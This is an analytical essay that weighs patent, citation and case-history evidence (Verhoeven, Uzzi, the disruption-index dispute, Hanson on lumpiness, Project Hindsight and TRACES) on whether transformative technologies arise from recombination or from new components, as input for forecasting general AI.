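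The cycles are weak evidence about where AI's components came from, because the index merges recombination and new components into one number. It also defines "new" very loosely, counting a technology as new if it was absent from AI patents for a year or if AI developers borrowed it from a field that had used it for decades. The stricter test would count both as recombination. In the early 1980s there were only about a hundred AI patent applications a year, so a few unusual patents could have moved the score.

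## Which patents turn out to matter most

The codes that Youn and colleagues counted imply that at least about 56 per cent of American patents recombine known components, and that at most about 2 per cent introduce a new one. These figures cover all patented inventions, but a forecaster of general AI wants to know what share of transformative technologies came from recombination. That share could be very different, because most patents matter little, and either recombination or new components may produce a disproportionate number of the few that matter a great deal.

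### From one share to the other

Economists who study patents usually call an invention a breakthrough if it had exceptional influence on later inventions, whatever its parts. Call the fraction of a route's inventions that become breakthroughs its hit rate. Bayes' rule then connects the two shares:

share of breakthroughs = share of inventions × (route's hit rate ÷ average hit rate)

The table applies the rule to 10,000 inventions. All the figures in it are invented.

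| Route | Inventions | Hit rate | Breakthroughs | Share of inventions | Share of breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origination | 200 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2% | 40% |
| Recombination | 5,800 | 1 in 200 | 29 | 58% | 58% |
| Refinement | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 40% | 2% |

There are 50 breakthroughs, so the average hit rate is 1 in 200. Originations succeed 20 times as often as the average, so 2 per cent of the inventions supply 2 × 20 = 40 per cent of the breakthroughs. Recombination has exactly the average hit rate, so it accounts for 58 per cent of both inventions and breakthroughs, and that share alone doesn't show how much more originations matter among the breakthroughs. If originations also had a hit rate of 1 in 200, and the other inventions still produced their 30 breakthroughs, originations would supply only about 3 per cent of the total.

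The answer therefore depends on relative hit rates. Several studies bear on them, mostly by counting how often later patents cite each patent.

### Unfamiliar combinations and variable results

*Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) measured how familiar each patent's components were to inventors at the time. Every earlier patent that used a component made it more familiar, but older uses counted for less. A use one year earlier counted as 0.82, five years earlier as 0.37, and ten years earlier as 0.14. Fleming scored combinations in a similar way and measured usefulness by later citations. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) reused the formula for component familiarity.

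Patents with new components or new combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, familiar combinations made results more predictable, but familiar components did not.

A wider spread can matter more than a lower average. Suppose conventional patents receive 10 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and unfamiliar ones receive 9, with a standard deviation of 7. If both followed a normal distribution, about 3 in 100,000 conventional patents would get more than 30 citations, compared with about 135 in 100,000 unfamiliar ones. (Real citation counts are much more skewed, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

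Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, studied 26 years of American biotechnology patents. They found that inventions that combined familiar components for the first time were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs, and less likely to fail. This conflicts with Fleming, who found that new combinations were less useful on average. The difference may be due to the field, or to Arts and Veugelers looking specifically at new combinations of familiar parts. They also found that the more familiar a component was, the less likely inventors were to use it in a new combination, so inventors may be neglecting the most productive kind of recombination.

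*The technological origins of radical inventions* examined 157 patents from a pool of more than 300,000 and found that, contrary to conventional wisdom, radical inventions drew more on existing knowledge than other inventions. This is also evidence for recombination, although a patent can build heavily on earlier work and still add a new component.

### New pairs and new sources

Relative hit rates can be read directly from a much larger study. Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers (2015), in *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators*, examined about 5.3 million inventions with patent applications filed between 1980 and 2011. They used an international classification with about 8,000 groups and looked for three kinds of novelty:

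- A new pair means that the patent joins two groups that no earlier patent had joined.
- A new technological source means that it cites a patent from a group that its own group had never cited.
- A new scientific source means that it cites research from a scientific field that its own group had never cited.

The "oncomouse", which Harvard geneticists engineered to be prone to cancer, has all three kinds of novelty. Its patents carry eight classification codes, which make 28 pairs, and four of those were new. One of the new pairs joined methods of animal reproduction to genetic engineering. Ten of its 64 links to the groups of cited patents were also new, as were 21 of its 40 links to scientific fields.

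Verhoeven and colleagues measured impact by counting citations to inventions filed up to 2003. In the table, a breakthrough is an invention whose citation count was at least five standard deviations above the average for its technology and year. About 18,000 inventions, or one in 200, qualified.

| What was new | Share of inventions | Share of breakthroughs | Ratio of the two shares | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
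| None of the three | 74% | 41% | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Technological source | 25% | 56% | 2.3 | 1% |
| Pair of groups | 7% | 22% | 3.0 | 2% |
| Scientific source | 1.7% | 12% | 7.0 | 4% |
| All three | 0.3% | 5% | 15.4 | 8% |

The last four rows overlap, and the first row covers inventions with none of the three kinds of novelty. At least one kind was present in 26 per cent of inventions and 59 per cent of breakthroughs. A hit rate of 8 per cent means one breakthrough for about every 12 ordinary inventions. Among inventions with none of the three kinds, there was one for about every 350. When Verhoeven and colleagues raised the threshold for a breakthrough to ten standard deviations, only 2,968 inventions qualified. About a tenth of these had all three kinds of novelty, 28 times as many as expected by chance.

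Part of this pattern is an artefact. An invention qualified as a breakthrough if it was an outlier in any one of its technology classes, so inventions with many codes had more chances to qualify. They also had more pairs that could be new. Verhoeven and colleagues controlled for the number of pairs and citations, the technical field, the year and several other factors. With these controls, inventions with all three kinds of novelty had about 2.3 times the odds of being a five-standard-deviation breakthrough, compared with inventions that had none. Inventions with a new pair but no new source had only 1.13 times the odds, and the evidence for that difference was weak.

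The raw ratios are the right input for Bayes' rule because the question is where breakthroughs come from, not whether novelty caused them. But they partly reflect how Verhoeven and colleagues defined a breakthrough, so the true ratios are probably lower.

Novelty did not help the typical invention. With similar controls, inventions with a new pair received about 9 per cent fewer citations, much as Fleming would have predicted. Only inventions with all three kinds of novelty did significantly better than those with none, by about 5 per cent.

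None of the rows isolates origination. The polymerase chain reaction is a clear case of recombination, yet it has all three kinds of novelty, because a patent can be the first in its group to cite a scientific field that other technologies have drawn on for years. Verhoeven and colleagues also assume that every technology combines existing parts. About a third of inventions had only one code, and they treated these as missing data on new pairs rather than as inventions that might not be combinations. The first row comes closest to refinement and contains 41 per cent of the breakthroughs, far more than the 2 per cent in the hypothetical example.

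### One surprising pair in a conventional patent

A new pair of codes may not be surprising if both codes are rare and inventors have had little opportunity to join them. *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (Kim, Cerigo and colleagues, 2015) therefore compares the number of patents that carry both codes with the number expected by chance. In its example, 20 of 41 patents carry code A and 16 carry code B, so the number expected to carry both by chance is 20 × 16 ÷ 41 = 7.8. Only one patent does. The standard deviation is 1.6, so the pair's score is (1 − 7.8) ÷ 1.6, or about −4.3. Strongly negative scores indicate unusual pairs, and strongly positive scores indicate conventional ones.

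Kim and colleagues scored the pairs on American patents from 1976 to 2001 and defined a hit as a patent in the top 5 per cent by citations over its first five years. Patents were most likely to be hits when their median pair was conventional but their least conventional pair was unusual, and least likely when they were unconventional throughout. *The two faces of inventions* (2016) similarly reports that biopharmaceutical patents had the most impact when they mixed components from near and distant fields.

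The best group in the analysis had a hit rate of almost 9 per cent, but Kim and colleagues chose the cut-offs that made this figure as high as possible. The pattern may be useful advice for an inventor, but the group contained only 0.1 per cent of patents and, by Bayes' rule, supplied less than 0.2 per cent of the hits. The method also can't credit a patent for introducing a new code, so it can't give a hit rate for origination.

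### New topics and high citation counts

A patent can attract many citations without containing a very new idea. Kaplan and Vakili measured novelty separately from citations by studying the text of 2,384 families of patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, which are hollow structures made of carbon atoms. They ran a topic model on the patents' abstracts. This algorithm finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. It produced 100 topics, which three nanotechnology experts named. The topics ranged from metal catalysts to reinforced golf balls.

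Kaplan and Vakili counted a patent as starting a topic if the topic made up more than 20 per cent of the patent's abstract and the inventors applied for it within the topic's first 12 months. They chose the 20 per cent threshold because it best matched the experts' choices of the first patent on each topic. By this test, 189 patents started a topic.

Only 20 of the 189 patents that started topics were breakthroughs, meaning they were among the 109 most cited. That is 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of other patents. Patents that started topics made up 8 per cent of the sample and 18 per cent of the breakthroughs. With other factors held at their averages, the probability of a breakthrough was 7.2 per cent for a patent that started a topic and 2.4 per cent for any other.

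Patents that drew on a narrow area were more likely to start a new topic. Patents that drew on technologically distant work tended to receive more citations, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main models. Kaplan and Vakili suggest that inventors need deep knowledge of one field to notice its anomalies, and that inventions drawing on many fields receive more citations because they can be applied in more fields. If they are right, studies based on citations overstate how much distant recombination contributes to new ideas.

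A patent can start a topic without creating a new component, though. For example, reinforcing a golf ball with nanotubes would count as recombination once nanotubes were available. The field also grew out of the discovery of fullerenes in 1985, which won a Nobel Prize, and comparing patents within the field can't measure how much that discovery contributed. Since the smallest topic contained nine patents, the method would probably also have missed a new idea that nobody took up.

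### Comparing a patent with earlier and later text

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) also analyses patent text, but uses it to score importance. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. A patent that resembles neither may just be odd, and one that resembles both probably belongs to an established line of work.

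The method doesn't need citations, which the American patent office did not record consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the work. Kelly and colleagues could therefore study patents as far back as 1840. They found waves of breakthroughs, driven by electricity and transport in the 1880s, by chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and by computers and communications starting in the 1980s. These fields clearly changed societies, so the score seems to measure more than fashions in patenting.

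But the score can't fairly measure how often each route succeeds, because a patent has to differ from earlier ones to score highly. An improvement like Watt's could transform an industry and still score low if its patent used the vocabulary of earlier engine patents. New wording also doesn't show whether an invention contains a new component or a new combination of old ones.

The result may also depend on the method used to measure how similar two texts are. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) compared several methods with the judgments of experts and non-experts. Recent language models matched those judgments significantly better than TF-IDF, an older method that compares the words two documents share and gives rare words more weight. This helps validate the measure of similarity, but even a perfect measure of similarity could misidentify which patents were important.

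### Citations and effects on society

Most of the hit rates above depend on citations, which measure use by later patentees. A vaccine that saves millions of lives could lead to few further patents, and a patent on a minor feature in a crowded field could receive hundreds of citations. Citations also depend on what inventors and examiners know about and choose to cite.

*Mega Firms and Recent Trends in the U.S. Innovation* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of discretion by counting how many later patents reuse a new pair of technologies, whether or not they cite the first patent to combine the two. One example is a 2006 Nike patent application that combined wireless transmission with shoes and clothing. The count still measures use by later patentees, and it can only rank new combinations against one another.

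Some evidence suggests that more valuable patents tend to be cited more. Kaplan and Vakili list studies that link citations to experts' estimates of a patent's worth, to whether owners keep paying renewal fees and to firms' stock market value, though they acknowledge that the relationship is noisy. Most of these are measures of value to the owner, which can differ greatly from a patent's effect on everyone else.

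Verhoeven and colleagues ran a test without citations, matching 196 inventions to the R&D 100 Awards, which expert panels give each year to new technologies they consider significant. Where the data allowed a comparison, 17 per cent of the winners had a new pair of groups, compared with 3 per cent of similar patents from firms that had won the award. After controls, patents with a new pair had about 1.8 times the odds of winning. But the panels judge products while they are still new, so the awards can't show which technologies later changed society.

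The best test of whether citations identify important patents comes from biotechnology. In *Inventions shaping technological trajectories*, Arts, Appio and van Looy used the history of the field to identify the 214 inventions that did most to shape it between 1976 and 2001, then tested whether patent indicators could pick them out. Indicators of later impact and economic value clearly outperformed indicators of novelty. This supports using citations to find important patents, at least in biotechnology. But only 117 of the 214 inventions were patented in that period, so a study of patents would have missed nearly half.

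Even if importance could be measured perfectly, most breakthrough patents would not be transformative technologies. If 5 per cent of patents are breakthroughs, the roughly 7.8 million American patents granted by 2010 include about 390,000 breakthroughs, and very few of these changed a whole society. In the data of Verhoeven and colleagues, the ratio for inventions with all three kinds of novelty rose from 6.5 to 15 to 28 as the threshold for a breakthrough rose from two standard deviations to five and then ten. Ratios from ordinary breakthroughs may therefore understate how much novelty contributes to transformative technologies.

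None of these studies gives a separate hit rate for patents with new components. By Bayes' rule, these patents' share of breakthroughs equals their share of all patents multiplied by the ratio of their hit rate to the average. If they make up 2 per cent of patents, the most the codes allow, they would supply about 5 per cent of breakthroughs with a hit rate 2.3 times the average, 30 per cent at 15 times, and more than half at 28 times.

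## What citations between scientific papers show

Citations between scientific papers might cover some discoveries that patent records miss. Researchers use these citations to measure how unusual a paper's sources are, whether the paper displaced earlier work, and how much of the influence within a field belongs to a few papers.

### Conventional sources with a few unusual pairs

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. It treated journals as the components being combined, so a paper that cites a chemistry journal and a physiology journal counts as combining those two journals.

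For each year, they counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists. They then used a computer to shuffle the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received, and counted the pairs again. Each pair's score compares the two counts, much as Kim and colleagues' scores did for patent codes. A negative score means that the journals appeared together less often than expected by chance. In 1980, the pair *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, making it conventional, while *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67, making it unusual.

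Most science was very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median score above 99.5, and fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero. To find papers with at least a few unusual pairs, Uzzi and colleagues ranked each paper's pairs from least to most conventional and took the score a tenth of the way up. That score was below zero in about 41 per cent of papers.

They defined a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations over eight years.

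| Paper's median pair | Paper's least conventional pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| In the more conventional half | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| In the more conventional half | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| In the less conventional half | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| In the less conventional half | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

Papers did best when they drew mainly on conventional pairs and added a few unusual ones. But only 6.7 per cent of papers fit this description, so by Bayes' rule they supplied 6.7 × 9.11 ÷ 5, or about 12 per cent, of the hits. Papers in the second row made up about 43 per cent of papers and supplied about half the hits. An unusual combination improves a paper's chances of being a hit, but most influential papers don't come about that way.

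Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7 per cent of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1 per cent of single-author papers. This fits Hartog and colleagues' finding that teams in industrial laboratories once produced more distant combinations, though here teams in general had the advantage.

Reference lists may make science look more conventional than it is. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, even though the new calculus had been important in working them out. The scores also can't identify a new principle. A physicist who reports a previously unknown effect may cite only the usual physics journals, and the paper will then look routine.

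### Late recognition and outsiders

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a stricter test, looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11 per cent of the roughly 1.06 million articles in their 2001 sample had any new pair. They scored each paper on its new pairs, giving a pair more weight if the two journals had rarely been cited alongside the same other journals. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its field.

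After controls, highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds of reaching the top 1 per cent by citations over 14 years than papers with no new pair. Their citation counts also varied more, as Fleming had found for patents with unfamiliar parts. But if highly novel papers are 1 per cent of all papers and reach the top group at about 1.4 times the average rate, they make up only about 1.4 per cent of that group.

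Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers had an advantage only when Wang and colleagues counted at least nine years of citations, so the eight-year count that Uzzi and colleagues used may miss some of the benefit of novelty. Because recognition of novel work comes late, citation counts are a weak guide to which AI methods of the past three years will matter.

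*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) describes a model built to predict which keywords and cited journals would occur together in tens of millions of papers and patents. Work with combinations that the model rated unlikely was more likely to reach the top 10 per cent by citations. Shi and Evans also found that such work tends to come from researchers who take on problems in disciplines far from their own. This is a problem for forecasting recombination by listing the most plausible combinations of existing parts, because influential work is disproportionately likely to come from combinations low on such a list.

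### The disruption index

A paper can use conventional sources and still make them obsolete. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith first developed for patents, tries to detect this from later citations. It sorts later papers into three groups: F papers cite the work but none of its sources, B papers cite both, and R papers cite only the sources. The index is

(F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

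and runs from −1 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the work made its sources irrelevant, and a negative score that later researchers still needed them. The table gives some invented examples.

| Work | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly replaces its sources | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mostly builds on its sources | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Mostly replaces its sources, but they are famous | 6 | 2 | 92 | 0.04 |
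| Has no recorded sources and one later citation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index from citations in the five years after publication. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which applied established theorems to the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. The work in both papers later won Nobel Prizes.

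But the index doesn't distinguish new principles from recombination. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses that copy their RNA into DNA scores −0.55, although it reported a newly discovered natural process. Google's patent on ranking web pages, which applied network theory to the links between them, scores 0.16.

Park and colleagues calculated scores for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for computing and communications patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06. In titles, verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common, while new pairs of words and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common.

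If the decline is real, recent work is more likely to build on existing methods than work from the 1950s was. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew. For example, a field that publishes 100 disruptive papers a year has a much lower average once its total output grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000. The number of disruptive papers probably matters more than their share for forecasting whether somebody will find a new idea for general AI.

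### The dispute over missing references

The last row of the table above shows how a gap in a database can make a paper look like a breakthrough. If the database is missing a paper's references, no later paper will appear to cite them, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such errors produced the reported decline.

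Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in Park and colleagues' data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped these from the published histograms, but they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also read 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Entries without recorded references had become less common over the decades, so the average score would have fallen even if science had not changed.

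Park and colleagues tried to rule out such effects by shuffling citations at random, as Uzzi and colleagues did. Holst and colleagues point out that a paper with no references still has none after the shuffle, so it keeps its maximum score. In their version of the test, the shuffled citations showed nearly the same decline as the real ones.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that much of the problem lies in SciSciNet, the free database that the critics partly relied on. About a fifth of the entries they could check were editorials, obituaries, books and other items that seldom cite anything, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers in the critics' sample, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. This seriously weakens the sample as evidence about the original data. It doesn't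 explain why removing the perfect scores from the original data had such a large effect, though that test also removes works that really had no references. Park and colleagues name several important ones, including the patent on monoclonal antibodies.

They also reran their analysis with the critics' correction for works without references. The score still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They call the decline for papers large because it is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the correction removes most of that decline, since 0.082 is only about a sixth of the uncorrected fall in the social sciences and less than a quarter of that in the physical sciences. What remains is still statistically clear. The correction removes less of the decline for patents, leaving it at roughly half the uncorrected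 falls.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

Longer reference lists also move the index away from 1, even if the work is just as original, because more later papers cite at least one of its sources and so count as B or R. Suppose a later paper has a 2 per cent chance of citing any given source. The chance that it cites at least one is 18 per cent if the work has 10 sources and 55 per cent if it has 40. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) reports that Huang and Xie made this objection and designed a rival index, which was much better at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't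 slowing after all*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the growth in citations and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether and extend their criticism to all its recent variants.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The list is less decisive than its length suggests. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, many of the studies apply similar indices to the same few databases, and the list includes the critique by Holst and colleagues because its regressions still show some decline. The studies that don't use citations are more independent, but they measure rather different things, such as how often new firms displace leading ones or how much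 new car models differ from old ones.

For AI, the evidence in the inventory conflicts. Tang and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness of AI papers fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took over the field. Cao and Cai found that disruptiveness declined in nearly all kinds of AI patents over the two decades to 2020. The rise among papers could mean that deep learning made older methods obsolete, but an influx of newcomers who cited only recent work would also raise the index.

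### Whether AI progress is lumpier than other research

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. It doesn't describe where an advance's parts came from, but it affects how likely one discovery is to take AI most of the way to general AI. Citations could measure lumpiness if larger advances attract more of them.

*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compares fields with different citation habits by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Aerospace engineering papers from 1999 averaged 5.65 citations, so one with 20 citations scores 20 ÷ 5.65 = 3.5. Developmental biology papers averaged 38.67, so one with 100 citations scores only 2.6.

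After this adjustment, the spread of scores was nearly the same in all the fields they examined. The scores were close to lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve with a variance of 1.3. In such a distribution, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of all citations and the top 10 per cent receive about 44 per cent.

The curve is not quite universal. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested 184 fields. If the curve were the same everywhere, about 10 per cent of the papers in each field would be among the top 10 per cent overall. In 55 fields the share was below 9 or above 11 per cent, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in the study of paper and wood. Leaving out papers with no citations, as Radicchi and colleagues had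 done, reduced the differences between fields. Waltman and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences may be real, with a few papers mattering more in some fields than in others.

The economist Robin Hanson used the shared curve to argue that AI progress is probably no more concentrated in a few large advances than progress in other fields. He was responding to people who expect one AI team to jump far ahead of the rest, which would require an unusually large advance. If citations reflect the size of advances, and citations are about equally unequal in most fields, AI would have to be a rare exception for that to happen. Hanson allows that some innovations, such as nuclear weapons, were large advances, but says that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements.

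Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This Google DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky stresses that the program discarded everything humans had learned about Go, then performed better, and improved very quickly. Hanson answered that one large advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of such events are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepted that AlphaGo, the earlier version of the program, was a lump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

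The earthquake comparison assumes that we know the distribution well. Seismologists have records of many earthquakes, but the history of AI contains few comparable advances, so each one should count for more as evidence. However, Yudkowsky chose AlphaGo Zero because it was striking, and it mastered a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence that a single program can improve abruptly than that AI research as a whole is lumpy.

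In the same interview, Hanson predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied, but this alone doesn't refute the argument about lumpiness, because many small advances can add up quickly.

### Size and rank

Hanson's argument fails if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than on its size. The table shows two imaginary fields.

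| Rank of advance | Size in field A | Size in field B | Citations in either field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 33 |

Field B is much lumpier, but the citations are identical. Hanson raised this objection in a later addition to the post, called such an outcome surprising, and asked for clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness.

The objection has some support. The *Science* article from which Hanson took the shared curve also describes a model in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many. This process could make citations very unequal even if the advances were similar in size. Radicchi and colleagues mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a similar curve, with a variance of about 1.1, although votes don't measure research advances. The curve may therefore come largely from how people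 divide their attention. Hanson conceded in the interview that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense".

Citations can also miss large jumps in capability that appear only when several advances are combined. A reader's comment under Hanson's post gives the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many improvements added nothing to the yield until they were combined in a working bomb, and then the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons. Every paper behind such a project could have an ordinary number of citations. This is a particular problem for technologies that arise by recombination, because their value may come from combining the parts.

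### Testing machine learning papers

Hanson proposed checking whether citations to recent machine learning papers are more unequal than citations in other fields. The studies of the shared curve don't show whether they are. Radicchi and colleagues included only one category of computer science, cybernetics, with 704 papers from 1999. The variance for cybernetics was 1.3, the same as the overall figure, but these papers came out well before deep learning became dominant.

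With a variance of 1.3, the curve roughly predicts that the most cited of 10,000 papers will have about 36 times the average number of citations. In the data for 1999, the top paper had 32 times the average in mathematics, which had 8,440 papers, and 37 times in microbiology, which had 9,761. If the top machine learning papers regularly had several hundred times the average in a field of similar size, Hanson's claim would fail this test.

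The test needs about five years of citations. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when the count covers only three years, but that a five-year count gives nearly the same result as a ten-year one. Papers published up to 2021 are therefore old enough to test, which includes papers from the early years of large language models but not those behind the most recent systems.

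## Case histories of transformative technologies

Patent and citation records split a technology into pieces. In a case history, a historian can trace and date all the pieces of one invention, including those nobody patented or published. But the historian has to choose which inventions to study and how far back to go, and these choices largely explain why the biggest studies disagree.

### Lone inventors and laboratories

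In *The Sources of Invention* (1958), the Oxford economist John Jewkes, with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, examined 61 twentieth-century inventions, from penicillin and the jet engine to the zip fastener, to find out whether large research laboratories had replaced the individual inventor. They concluded that people working without the backing of a research institution had done much of the pioneering work on more than half of the inventions.

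The result depends on which stage of the work counts. Frank Whittle began work on the jet engine largely on his own initiative, but governments and companies paid for most of the engineering that made it useful. Jewkes and colleagues also chose the 61 inventions by judgement, and included the zip fastener, which few people would say changed society. Their finding is about who invented things rather than where the parts came from. It still qualifies Hartog and colleagues' finding about corporate laboratories, because those laboratories can produce the most new combinations while outsiders begin many of the inventions that matter.

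### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn whether its research spending had paid off. It studied 20 weapons and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer, and where possible compared each with the older equipment it replaced. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for knowledge that the newer design used and the older one did not. They then traced that knowledge from person to person back to whoever had thought of it and first tested it. They called each such step an event.

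*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes 710 events. Its director, Raymond Isenson, classed 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science. Most of the military systems studied each drew on 100 to 150 advances made since 1945, though the teams had time to document only some of these. The simplest system, the howitzer, needed between five and seven.

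Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967) that only 10 per cent of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier equipment. This suggests that engineers seldom improved a weapon just by rearranging existing parts. New components are rare when counted by patent codes. The two results may differ because a Hindsight event could be as small as a better steel for gun barrels, which might never get a patent code of its own. The 10 per cent figure is also probably too low, because the teams mostly ignored technology from before 1945.

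The first Polaris missile illustrates why the number of new parts is a poor guide to how much a technology matters. Its designers used surprisingly little new technology. They based the launch tube mainly on torpedo launchers from before 1945, and took part of the suspension from the gear that stops aircraft on landing. But because a submerged submarine could launch the missile, an enemy could no longer hope to destroy all of America's weapons in a first strike, and this changed nuclear strategy.

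Isenson counted every event equally because, he argued, a transistor would be little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other electronic parts were still bulky and unreliable. This is a fair point about parts that depend on one another, but equal counting gives the transistor the same weight as an improved capacitor. The 91 per cent therefore shows that technological advances were numerous, but not that they were more important than the scientific ones.

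Project Hindsight also provides a rare check on claims that all the parts of a technology already exist. In at least three cases, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Bullpup and Lance missiles, development began after somebody had wrongly assured the department that the necessary knowledge was in hand. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the events came after development had started. Isenson explained that engineers judge a proposed design by extrapolating from their experience, and they have to extrapolate further for more advanced designs. All three systems eventually entered service, but only after more research. A forecaster should still expect engineers to underestimate how many new components a technology needs.

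### Why TRACES reached the opposite view

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study that challenged Hindsight. For TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

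| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 pieces of military equipment | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| Object of the search | Advances on the previous equipment | The innovation's whole history |
| Earliest date | About 1945, or 1935 for science | The 1850s |
| Categories | Science or technology | Non-mission research, mission-oriented research or development |
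| Main result | 9% science | About 70% non-mission research |

Non-mission research, meaning research without a practical goal, was most common in the TRACES histories 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is when Hindsight's teams would usually have stopped looking. For example, TRACES begins its history of ferrites, the magnetic ceramics in early computer memories, with crystal chemistry in 1895. The history shows the most activity in the 1930s and ends in the early 1950s, when computers gave ferrites a commercial use. Hindsight's cut-off dates would have excluded much of this history.

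Suppose a technology depends on 50 scientific and 50 technological events. Counting all of them gives science 50 per cent of the credit. If 45 of the scientific events happened before 1935 and 5 of the technological ones before 1945, Hindsight's rules exclude those earlier events. That leaves 5 scientific events and 45 technological ones, so science gets 10 per cent of the credit on the same facts.

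Isenson acknowledged that Hindsight could not show the long-term value of basic research, because many important discoveries came before the period it covered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), written for the US Congress, likewise concluded that innovations depend on decades-old research, often from seemingly unrelated fields.

The dates explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Their categories also don't match, because scientific research with a military purpose counts as science in one and as mission-oriented in the other. TRACES stopped at the first innovation, leaving out later engineering, and its sample of five innovations is very small. Each sponsor also got a result that suited it. The Department of Defense learned that it had directly paid for 85 per cent of the events behind its own weapons, and the National Science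 Foundation learned that innovation depends on the kind of research it funds.

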